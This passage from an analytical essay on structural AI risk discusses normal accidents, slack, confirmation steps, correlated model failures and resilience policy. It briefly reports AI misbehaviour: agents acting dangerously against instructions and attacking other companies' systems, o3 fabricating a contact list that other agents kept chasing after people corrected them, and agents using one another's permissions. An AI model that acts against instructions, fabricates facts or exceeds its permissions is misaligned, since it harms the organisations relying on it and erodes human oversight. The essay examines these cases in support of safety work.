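*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) keeps the abstract idea of structural risk and extends it. Its first two categories largely match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions, and it adds a third, harmful feedback loops. In the main example, companies race to release AI systems and cut corners on safety. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset invest more, which speeds up the race and deepens distrust between states. Kilian argues that US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips set off a black market and accelerated China's own chip industry. If so, a government can strengthen a loop by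 acting on only one part of it.

Kilian recommends an index that tracks how fast AI is spreading, how deeply companies and armed forces have integrated it, how well policy is keeping up and how dependent people have become. Analysts could feed its values into simulations and war games. Kilian concedes that many of the values would rest on expert judgement. A government might use the index to see where pressure is building, but could not use it to determine which rule would relieve that pressure. Kilian's other proposals are more concrete and include off switches and limited lifespans for AI agents.

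Defining structural risk more broadly makes the term less useful for choosing between remedies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test at least separates harms that one agent could have prevented from harms that no single agent could have. Kilian concludes that accidents, misuse and structural risks all belong in one category, which may be true, but a category that broad doesn't help a government decide what to do about any one of them.

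### Does "accident" hide negligence?

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to the two-way split on moral grounds. The paper is about existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, and argues that the word "accident" then excuses people who should have known better. Krueger also rejects the word "misuse", arguing that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger therefore thinks that most existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change.

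Several researchers disagreed in the comments. Steven Byrnes wrote, "People get blamed for accidents all the time, right?" and pointed out that the official inquiry into Three Mile Island had "Accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later the first author of a Google DeepMind paper on AI safety, argued that "accident" can even invite blame when a company has sold a product, as with Boeing and the 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural", not "accident", suggested that nobody in particular was at fault.

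Krueger called this a good point but still worried that the word "accident" leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them towards less caution. Krueger said the main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes agreed. If two countries fought a war with advanced AI on both sides and everyone died in the crossfire, Byrnes would not call it an accident, and would not necessarily call it misuse either.

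Part of this dispute is about the connotations of a word, which vary between fields. One commenter noted that road safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it suggests that nobody is to blame, while another noted that aviation uses it for any crash. The more important problem is that "accident" covers very different degrees of fault. A comment under Clarke's post lists five that lawyers distinguish:

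1. Intent: the person wanted the harm.
2. Oblique intent: the harm was a known side effect.
3. Recklessness: the person knew there was a chance of harm.
4. Negligence: the person should have known there was a chance of harm.
5. Accident: nobody could have expected the person to know.

Amodei and colleagues define an accident only as unintended harm that comes from poor design, so the term can cover at least the last three. These call for different responses. Penalties could deter a reckless developer, but they would do little to prevent harm that nobody could have expected.

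Replacing "accident" with "recklessness" would create another problem. Rob Bensinger, also commenting under Krueger's post, predicted that researchers who did not feel reckless in their daily work would conclude that the warning was not about them. Barkett and colleagues describe how this could happen, arguing that AI companies may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety evaluation, because the pressures on them also shape the evaluations. Krueger would probably call much of this negligence. The disagreement matters for policy because the threat of punishment works best on people who can recognise that they are taking a risk.

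### How Google DeepMind and the International AI Safety Report sort risks

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They group risks by the remedies needed into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and stress that these groups overlap and do not cover every risk.

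The old accident class divides into misalignment and mistakes. A misaligned AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly, for any case where the reason for the harmful output lies in the model or its training, even if the model could not state that reason. In a mistake, the reason lies outside the system. Their example is an AI that tells a normally funny joke about death to someone at a funeral that it has not been told about. Developers can look for misalignment by examining the model, but to find mistakes they have to look at the setting where people use it.

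The paper focuses on misuse and misalignment. It leaves out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot easily create. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and Shah and colleagues expect it to work for AI as well. They make two exceptions: an AI that invents a dangerous technology without realising the danger, and military uses, where competition could lead to deployment despite the risks.

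Perrow's theory casts doubt on that confidence because it holds that safety measures can contribute to accidents, as the zirconium in the Fermi reactor did. Shah and colleagues also describe how complexity can arise inside an AI system. When a system splits a problem into many smaller ones, the part solving one of them may lack information about the overall priorities, and the part combining the answers may lack information about how the others reached them. They compare this to how managers treated the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* disaster.

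Remedies for one kind of risk can also worsen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI that reliably does what people want can also serve people with terrible aims. They think developers could in principle avoid this tradeoff.

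Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They define systemic risks as those from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy.

| | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
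|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate harm** | Misuse | Malicious use, such as fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons |
| **Unintended harm** | Misalignment and mistakes | Malfunctions, meaning unreliable systems and loss of control |
| **Wider effects** | Structural risks | Systemic risks to jobs and human autonomy |
| **Put aside** | Mistakes and structural risks | Bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright |

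The first edition of the Safety Report, in 2025, covered the four topics that Bengio and colleagues set aside in the second. They narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of a United Nations scientific panel. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that panel's seven domains include the environment and human rights.

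The systemic risks in the Safety Report cover only one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions, the effects of AI on society. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the pace of development can push companies to put speed before safety, but they discuss this as a difficulty in managing risks. A reader who consulted only the chapter on risks could miss the kind of pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe found behind the Uber crash. Bengio, who chairs the report, discussed dangerous behaviour by AI and competitive pressure together in September 2026, after AI agents had attacked other companies' systems. He said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that leading companies' agents had acted dangerously against instructions, and that the companies describe themselves as locked in a race.

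### Where normal accidents belong

Normal accidents are unintended, so they aren't misuse. Despite their name, they look structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because the risk would remain if any one operator behaved better. A more competent or cautious engineer, the usual remedy for accidents, would not prevent them.

The answer changes if the agent is the designer. Competition did not force Babcock & Wilcox to design steam generators with so little slack, since other manufacturers sold reactors with more slack in the same market. A different decision by that one company would have reduced the risk. The case therefore fits the accident class, as long as the remedy is to redesign the system and not just to tell people to take more care.

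If Maas is right that competition rewards speed, a developer that slows its agents down so that people can check them may lose customers to one that does not. An accident would then result partly from the agents' design and partly from the market, and developers would be unlikely to change the design unless the market changed.

Normal accidents fit Shah and colleagues' groups even less well. In their scheme, a mistake comes from one AI system that produces a short sequence of outputs, and structural risks develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time to counteract them, so a fast chain of failures across many systems belongs to neither group. Kilian's example of such a chain is the "flash crash" of 2010, when the New York stock market fell by more than a thousand points within minutes, partly because trading programs misread signals. Shah and colleagues do not claim that their groups cover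 everything, but Perrow's theory predicts that the worst accidents will be of the kind the groups leave out, and a laboratory that planned its safety research around the four groups could easily overlook them.

A more useful question may be who controls the connections between the parts that failed. If one company controls them all, as Babcock & Wilcox did when it designed the whole steam system, it can add slack by itself, and a regulator can order it to. When the connections run between companies, as with the trading firms, each company can slow down only its own part and puts itself at a disadvantage by doing so. The remedy then has to include a rule or agreement that binds all of them.

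## Loosening the coupling around AI systems

Adding slack is the proposal that follows most directly from Perrow's theory. Nobody knows how to make a large neural network simple, but people decide what to connect it to, how fast it may act and what it may change. Slack also helps with failures that nobody predicted. If an engineer puts an hour between two systems, the staff have an hour to deal with whatever goes wrong in the first one before it affects the second.

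### The containment condition

An hour of slack is useful only if someone can act within it. A failure stays contained when:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to spread

The time to spread runs from the first error until the error does harm outside the part of the system where it began. Suppose an agent that updates a company's customer records starts writing wrong addresses at nine in the morning. An alarm goes off after four minutes, an engineer takes ten minutes to decide that the alarm is real, and cutting off the agent's access takes one more minute, so the response takes 15 minutes in total. If the company prints letters from the records every evening, the engineer has hours to spare. If other agents read the records within seconds and send orders to a warehouse, the same response comes too late to stop the errors from spreading.

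A person who reviews an agent's work afterwards can catch harm in time if it takes hours or days to spread, but if it spreads in seconds, the company needs an automatic stop or a check before the agent acts. A check beforehand works however fast the harm would spread, because the agent has to wait for the result, but the company loses the benefit of the agent's speed.

Delay can also cause harm that multiplies. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that this often happens in closely connected systems, while the downsides of acting early often only add up. If the number of affected systems doubles every minute, about a thousand times as many will be affected after 15 minutes as after five. Kolt and colleagues conclude that manual oversight may not work at that scale, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks.

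The condition is hard to check. A failure may spread along a path that nobody has mapped, as the oil did on the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, so an engineer may greatly overestimate how long it will take to spread. There is also no upper limit on how long detection may take. For example, a longer delay before each decision would not have revealed the bias in the healthcare model that underestimated Black patients' needs.

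### Pauses and speed limits

A speed limit works even if nobody notices the failure. If an agent may send at most 20 messages an hour, a fault that goes unnoticed for a day can produce no more than 480 bad messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, suggests similar limits on how many other agents an agent may start and how often agents may call outside services. It also suggests giving each agent a fixed lifespan, after which it shuts down.

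The best evidence about pauses, which temporarily stop a whole system, comes from financial markets. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program was selling E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 of them between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, although the program kept selling until 2:51.

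The five-second pause was too short for most people to decide anything, but long enough for trading programs. According to the US regulators' report, reproduced in part by Misunderstood Finance (2010), a pause lets traders reassess their strategies and lets algorithms reset their parameters. CME Group (2010) similarly said that the pause brought buyers back by letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange had more reason than the regulators to praise its own device. This is also a single case, and nobody can know whether prices would have turned at that moment anyway. An advisory committee judged that the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

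At about the same time, a second shortage of buyers hit individual shares. The regulators explained that one trader's withdrawal has little effect on a market, but if many withdraw at once, the only prices left may be "stub quotes", placeholder offers that nobody expects to use. Some of these were as low as a penny. The exchange's halt had stopped buyers and sellers together, but traders who withdrew individually to protect themselves left the market running without them. AI companies could face the same problem, because a company that switches off its agents may withdraw a service that other companies' systems rely on.

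The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, approved a rule for all US exchanges in June 2010. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), exchanges had to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five.

Automatic halts had a harder test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, volatility set off 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded products. Most of these products were funds that trade like stocks and whose price should follow the value of their holdings. Other safeguards against a sell-off had kept nearly half of the funds' underlying securities from trading at the opening on the New York Stock Exchange. Without those prices, traders had trouble telling what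 the funds were worth. Fund prices fell quickly and set off more halts. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said that some funds had traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, as Markets Media reported. The SEC's study found that opening procedures and trading rules had made matters worse, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

The safeguards were only part of the cause. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung widely, although all Nasdaq-listed stocks had opened on time, and four in five exchange-traded products were never halted. But the day shows that pausing only part of a connected system can cause trouble, because the other parts keep running with information missing. If a company halts an agent that supplies prices to other agents, those agents need to stop too or have a safe way to work without the prices.

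### Confirmation steps

Bianchi and colleagues apply the idea of slack to self-driving cars. A conference panellist had suggested combining these cars with large language models, so that passengers could talk to the car and ask it to explain its actions. The language model would then need a connection to the steering, brakes and accelerator. To loosen that connection, they propose a screen that asks the user, "Would you like to perform operation X?", so that a misunderstood sentence cannot move the car before somebody answers.

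Under the containment condition, such a screen suits a change of destination, because nothing bad happens while the car waits. It doesn't suit emergency braking, because a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 55 metres in the two seconds a driver might take to read the question and tap the screen. The designer has to identify which of the car's operations are safer without a delay, and the system needs a separate, faster path for them.

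A request for confirmation must also reach the right person. Bianchi and colleagues mention children who used Amazon's voice assistant to order toys without their parents realising. If the assistant had asked the speaker to confirm the order, the child could have said yes.

Even a well-chosen reviewer may stop reading the requests. Someone who needs two minutes to check a request properly can check 30 an hour. If a team of agents sends 300 an hour, either most requests wait or the reviewer spends 12 seconds on each. Reid and colleagues write that reviewers then usually start to trust the system's output, tire of approving requests and approve by reflex, and over time may lose the skill to judge the work at all. The company still formally has a human check, and the reviewer may still get the blame for a bad approval.

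One proposal treats human attention as a limited supply. The company limits the number of reviews per person, and when requests exceed that limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or wait for more reviewers. Automatic rules handle actions that are minor and easy to undo. Managers can also test how well human review works by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers fail this test, the confirmation step adds delay without making the system safer.

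### Limited permissions and separate systems

Narrow permissions limit the damage even when a failure spreads too fast for anyone to respond, because an agent can't directly damage a system it can't reach. But agents can use one another's permissions. An agent that isn't allowed to make payments can ask one that is, and the second may comply, because developers generally don't train language models to question the authority behind an instruction. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass on less authority than it holds, and that the system check permission again at every sensitive action. If an agent has started other agents, they may keep working after it is stopped unless the shutdown order reaches them too.

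Companies can also restrict what systems send each other. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks an office chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, an empty "departure airport" field stops the booking until the chatbot asks the contractor. The form reveals the missing fact before anyone spends money, and neither agent has to be more intelligent.

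Separation between agents can fail easily, as it did in the AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, while people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. The false belief could spread through the shared files without anyone sending a message. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with who created it and on what evidence, and saving copies of earlier states so that people can undo mistakes. They also note that using agents from different companies did not prevent this mistake.

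### Why copies of one model make poor backups

A company might have three AI models check every payment, so that a bad payment goes through only if all three miss it. Whether this works depends on how often the models fail for the same reason. Reliability engineers have a simple formula for such common-mode failures called the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 (Rausand and Lundteigen, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*).

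Let p be the chance that any one backup fails, n the number of backups, and b the share of failures that have a common cause. The model assumes that a common cause disables every backup at once, which happens with probability bp. Otherwise each backup has to fail by itself, with probability (1 − b)p, and the chance that all n do so is that number multiplied by itself n times. Adding the two gives the chance that all the backups fail:

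P = bp + ((1 − b)p)^n

The sum counts the rare overlap between the two cases twice, but the error is tiny when p is small. With p at 1%, the formula gives these chances:

| Share of failures with a common cause | 2 backups | 3 backups | 10 backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | practically zero |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
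| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

With b at 10%, three backups are about a thousand times more likely to all fail than three independent ones. Adding seven more barely changes P, because it can never fall below bp. Lowering that floor requires making each backup more reliable or making the backups less likely to fail from the same cause. For industrial safety equipment, Rausand and Lundteigen report a widely used checklist that puts b between 0.5% and 10%.

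Language models appear to share many of their failures. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that every model failed the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems. The best single model failed 16.4%, so nearly a third of its errors were on problems that every other model also got wrong. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. But if the share is close to a third, adding models can remove at most about two-thirds of the best model's errors on such problems.

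How often every model fails on the same question depends heavily on the question's format. Among multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, Chen found none that every model got wrong, partly because some model will usually guess right. With the answer options removed, Chen found 10 out of 79 that every model got wrong. The second result is closer to the situation of agents that write code or plan a series of steps, since they have no list of options to guess from.

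Models also tend to make the same mistakes, which is worse for a backup than making different ones, because matching wrong answers look like confirmation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If that trend continues, the accurate models that companies want as backups will become less independent of each other.

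A vote among models can therefore do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote sometimes missed it because models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. One of the three models, GPT-4o, was already old by then.

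Combining different models still works better than repeating one. Chen compared repeated answers from the best model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.80, with answers from different models of similar quality, whose errors had a correlation of 0.42. Combining three answers from the mixed group was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* collects two results from programming, where mistakes are easier to detect. In the first, a majority vote among three versions of a program written by AI agents cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the second, combining models made programs more reliable, but the improvement was less than half of what would be expected if their errors were independent.

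Using different suppliers does not guarantee different failures, because systems can also share a cause of failure outside the models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that models from different companies can all fail together if they consult the same corrupted database. The problem is older than AI. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that programs written separately by different people could also fail together, as *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) notes. A regulator who wants real backups should therefore ask how often all the systems fail on the same cases, not how many suppliers a company uses. Average agreement between pairs of models is a poor substitute for that rate. Chen used it to estimate that all 67 models would fail together on about 2.1% of the mathematics problems, which was less than half the true rate.

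### Objections to adding slack

The halts of 2015 showed that Perrow's warning about backups applies to slack too. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid mixing different equipment because the variety makes the system more complex and maintenance errors more likely.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that some companies will let AI agents respond first when a service breaks down and call a person only when the agents are stuck. He expects the agents to fix many incidents, but eventually to meet a failure they don't understand and make it worse by trying to repair it. The engineers who arrive late will then have to work out both the original fault and what the agents did to it, perhaps while the agents are still trying to repair it.

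This is a prediction rather than an actual case, but the containment condition explains why it is plausible. An automatic repairer shortens the time it takes to decide what to do about familiar failures, but can lengthen it for strange ones, the kind Perrow's theory is about. A device that only stops or limits things is easier to predict than one that chooses its own remedy. It can still cause harm, as in 2015, but it leaves less for the people who arrive later to sort out.

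Competition also discourages slack, but Reid and colleagues' account of the market in mid-2026, based on conversations with companies, suggests that this pressure has limits. Companies with customer-facing agents gave them narrow tasks and strict controls, often with only one agent active at a time, because they feared for their reputation or had to answer to regulators. They rarely built systems in which many agents worked together. But these companies had not yet found a clear use for more independent agents, so they gave up little by being cautious. They may become less cautious once greater independence is profitable.

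Competition also discourages variety. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared system can seem best to each organisation and still leave society worse off, because everyone's errors then coincide (summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026). No single buyer bears that shared risk, so buyers have little reason to choose a slightly worse model for the sake of variety.

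The hardest problem is that agents now connect organisations that used to have slack between them. A company that wrote all of its own agents may still not control the whole system, because a customer can send an agent that the company didn't build and can't stop. The customer's agent may also answer a confirmation question that the company meant for a person.

Reid and colleagues sort arrangements of AI agents by how much common authority they have. Inside one company, managers can stop every agent. On a shared platform, the members can agree on rules and give the operator power to enforce them. CME could similarly halt E-Mini trading for everyone because the trading took place on its exchange. Such a halt depends on central authority, which has the drawbacks Perrow saw in centralising a complex system. On the open internet, agents deal with strangers without an operator between them, so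 nobody can pause them all. A company there can add slack only by delaying or checking requests from strangers' agents, and some of those agents will take their business elsewhere.

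## Resilience when prevention fails

On the open internet nobody can stop every agent at once, so some failures will get past whatever slack companies have added. The harm they do depends on what people prepared beforehand. Prevention lowers the chance of a failure, while resilience is the capacity to limit the damage, recover and adapt. A company that tests an agent before letting it edit customer records is working on prevention. If it also backs up the records every night, it can restore them after an error that its tests missed.

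### Anticipation against trial and error

The idea goes back to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who compared two strategies for dealing with danger in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Under anticipation, central regulators control each new trial slowly to prevent errors. Under resilience, many people try things quickly, make small errors and learn from them. Wildavsky granted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually better.

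Short (1990), a review in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* of Wildavsky's book, sets out the book's three premises. The first is that nobody can be certain about the effects of something new. The second is that the same acts and objects bring both safety and harm, so a government that bans a danger may also lose some safety. The third, which Wildavsky calls the rule of sacrifice, is that a system as a whole stays stable only if its parts take risks. He uses this rule to argue against state rescues of large firms.

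Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. For example, a city that gets snow every January and knows that ploughs clear it should buy ploughs in the autumn. If either kind of knowledge is missing, he recommends relying more on resilience and less on anticipation, because preventive measures may do more harm than good and use up money that would have made people safer elsewhere.

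Wildavsky's argument has conflicting implications for normal accidents. Nobody expects the interaction that causes one, so predictability is low and his conditions favour resilience. But ten years before his book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, wrote that where the slightest error could spread through a whole system and end in catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. That situation is close to what Perrow later called tight coupling. Short raises a similar problem with Wildavsky's trust in backups and competitive markets, which divide risk only if the parts fail independently.

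Wildavsky's main evidence is that society has become safer even though people keep introducing new hazards, and that rich countries cope with disasters better than poor ones. Short replies that scientists discovered many of the "new" hazards by monitoring old activities, and that public health might not have improved as much if governments had been as passive as Wildavsky wanted. Short also doubts that companies' short-term interests fit the kind of trial and error that makes people safer. This doubt applies strongly to AI if Maas is right that companies hide incidents to protect their secrets, because then the public suffers from the errors and only one company learns from them. Even when everyone learns, the errors often hurt people other than those who gain from the trials.

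### What the choice turns on

The expected yearly loss from a failure is the chance that it happens in a given year times the loss if it does. Halving the chance through prevention reduces the expected loss as much as halving the loss through resilience, so neither approach is better in principle. The choice depends on what each measure costs, how many kinds of failure it covers, and whether anyone can recover from the loss.

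Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network of AI agents has a 2% chance each year of a failure that costs $10 billion, an expected loss of $200 million a year. Testers can foresee half of the possible failures. A testing programme would halve the chance of those but not affect the rest, so the total chance would fall from 2% to 1.5%. A recovery plan, with backups, trained staff and a way to work manually, would cut the loss from any failure by 40%, whatever caused it. Each measure costs $20 million a year.

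| Measures | Yearly chance | Loss per failure | Expected yearly loss | Saving after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $10 billion | $200 million | – |
| Testing | 1.5% | $10 billion | $150 million | $30 million |
| Recovery plan | 2% | $6 billion | $120 million | $60 million |
| Both | 1.5% | $6 billion | $90 million | $70 million |

The recovery plan does better here because it also covers failures that nobody foresaw. Testing would do better if testers could foresee more than 80% of the failures. If they could foresee all of them but their tests stopped only a fifth, the recovery plan would again do better. The share of failures that testers foresee and the share of those that their tests stop correspond to Wildavsky's two conditions, predictability and knowing what to do.

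Testing and a recovery plan together are better than either alone, but testing adds only $10 million a year once the plan exists, compared with $30 million without it. This is because each measure shrinks the loss that the other can reduce. A government with a good recovery plan can therefore reasonably spend less on prevention, as long as the plan works and people can recover from the loss.

### Preparing for surprises

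The writer Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" to mean an extreme event that people fail to predict but find easy to explain afterwards. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, a law article first circulated in 2023, Kolt (2024) argues that AI will produce such events and that the American and European proposals of the time neglected them. Kolt calls for rules that aim to anticipate large-scale harm, several different strategies that are unlikely to fail together, oversight methods that still work as AI use grows, constant testing of new rules, and cost-benefit analysis that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

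Many of the measures Kolt proposes would give governments information about AI systems. Governments could test the newest systems themselves, require developers to report their own audits, or protect and pay employees who disclose dangers. Kolt also advises against relying on a single regulator. In one version, private auditing firms would compete for AI companies' business, within goals that the government sets. An auditor that needs a company's business has a reason to be lenient, however, so the government would still have to check the auditors.

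Kolt's most original suggestion is to run experiments on the rules. A government might offer rewards to people who find flaws in high-risk AI systems, randomly assign participants to different rewards, and see which reward brings in the most useful information. It could then plant flaws and count how many the participants find. Kolt shifts Wildavsky's trial and error from the technology mainly to the regulation, where mistakes usually do less damage and are easier to reverse.

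The money could come from a safety tax on developers or from public subsidies for safety work. Kolt intends these measures to add to prevention, though most of them are themselves preventive, since the purpose of finding dangers early is to stop them. Kolt rejects the strict precautionary principle, which puts safety above everything else, because restrictions can also do harm. Some COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, made it harder for people to get medical care.

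*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) focuses on what society can do once an AI capability exists and is spreading. It divides the path to harm into five stages: developers create a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Most safety measures for advanced AI act on the first two stages. The paper proposes responses for the other three, which it calls avoidance, defence and remedy.

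In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its secrets and sell them to a foreign state. The company can avoid some attacks by making employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and by letting only a few people open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval. As a remedy, it can keep false documents on its servers, so the buyer cannot trust what the thief has sold.

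The example also shows that whether a measure counts as prevention or resilience depends on which event one calls the failure. Staff training prevents the theft, but it also makes society more resilient to the spread of AI that writes persuasive emails. People who disagree about prevention versus resilience may only have different failures in mind.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to repeat a three-step cycle. People identify and assess a risk, find and compare responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. They use the results in the next round. The third step is often the slowest. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and an AI capability can spread much faster.

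Bernardi and colleagues give two main reasons for not relying on control of the technology alone. First, training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper, so governments would have to supervise ever smaller developers. They cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and another company's claim two years later that it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. Second, anyone with a copy of a model can remove its safeguards, often cheaply. They therefore present adaptation as a complement to prevention. They want governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for it, and they ask AI companies to release new models in stages so that everyone else has time to prepare.

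### Resilience in place of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that resilience should replace one kind of prevention, which they call nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or bans on publishing models.

Their first objection is that such limits are hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, costs keep falling, and malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule. Their second is that the limits make society more fragile. If only a few companies may build models, many products will share the same flaws, a risk they compare to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that has relied on keeping a model secret is also unprepared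 if someone steals it.

They take their definition of resilience from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Narayanan and Kapoor add that this capacity has two parts. When harm occurs, it should be less severe. When a shock occurs, such as the theft of a model, it should be less likely to lead to harm at all. They sort the measures into four groups:

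1. Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building knowledge and capacity, for example through research on risks, technical experts in government and better public understanding of AI.
3. Building defences that help whatever AI becomes, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and AI tools for the people who defend software.
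4. Spreading AI more widely, through competition, published models and several regulators in place of one.

Governments would pay for much of this resilience work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to underinvest in training workers and the public to use AI, because everyone benefits, not only the company that pays. They also want defences placed close to the point of attack. Against AI-written scam emails, they prefer better email filters and browser warnings to a model that refuses to write persuasive emails, since the model has no way to distinguish a marketer from a thief. They still support training models to behave well, but not as the main defence.

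The plan's main weakness is in its fourth group of measures, as "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges. Publishing models and encouraging competition would make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, harder to control if anyone ever built one. The paper presents the first three groups as measures nobody should regret, and recommends the fourth "cautiously", with readiness to change course.

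They would also reject the calculation with p and L. In their view nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. Part of this objection does not apply to the comparison between testing and a recovery plan. Each saves a fraction of the same p × L, so when they cost the same, the size of p × L does not affect which one saves more. But the answer still depends on what share of failures testers can foresee, which nobody can measure in advance either.

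In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they should have been clearer that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as potential catastrophes.

### A registry of if-then plans

These proposals include little about who would do what on the day of a serious failure. Isaak Mengesha (2026) focuses on that question in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The leading AI companies have published policies on when they will hold back a model or strengthen its safeguards. Mengesha argues that these policies assume prevention will work, and that each covers only one company. If prevention fails, the people who need to act together may be discussing the problem for the first time.

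Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, kept by a public authority. It would work like this:

1. An independent panel, whose members change regularly, writes a library of scenarios. They include technical, economic and security failures, and some that cross from one field to another.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies each file a plan for the scenarios that concern them. Every plan has the same three parts: if this trigger occurs, then we will take this action, with these resources. The registry records the date, so nobody can change a plan afterwards without others knowing.
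3. Reviewers compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, score them and test them against difficult cases.
4. Drills and real incidents show which plans worked, and the panel updates the scenarios.

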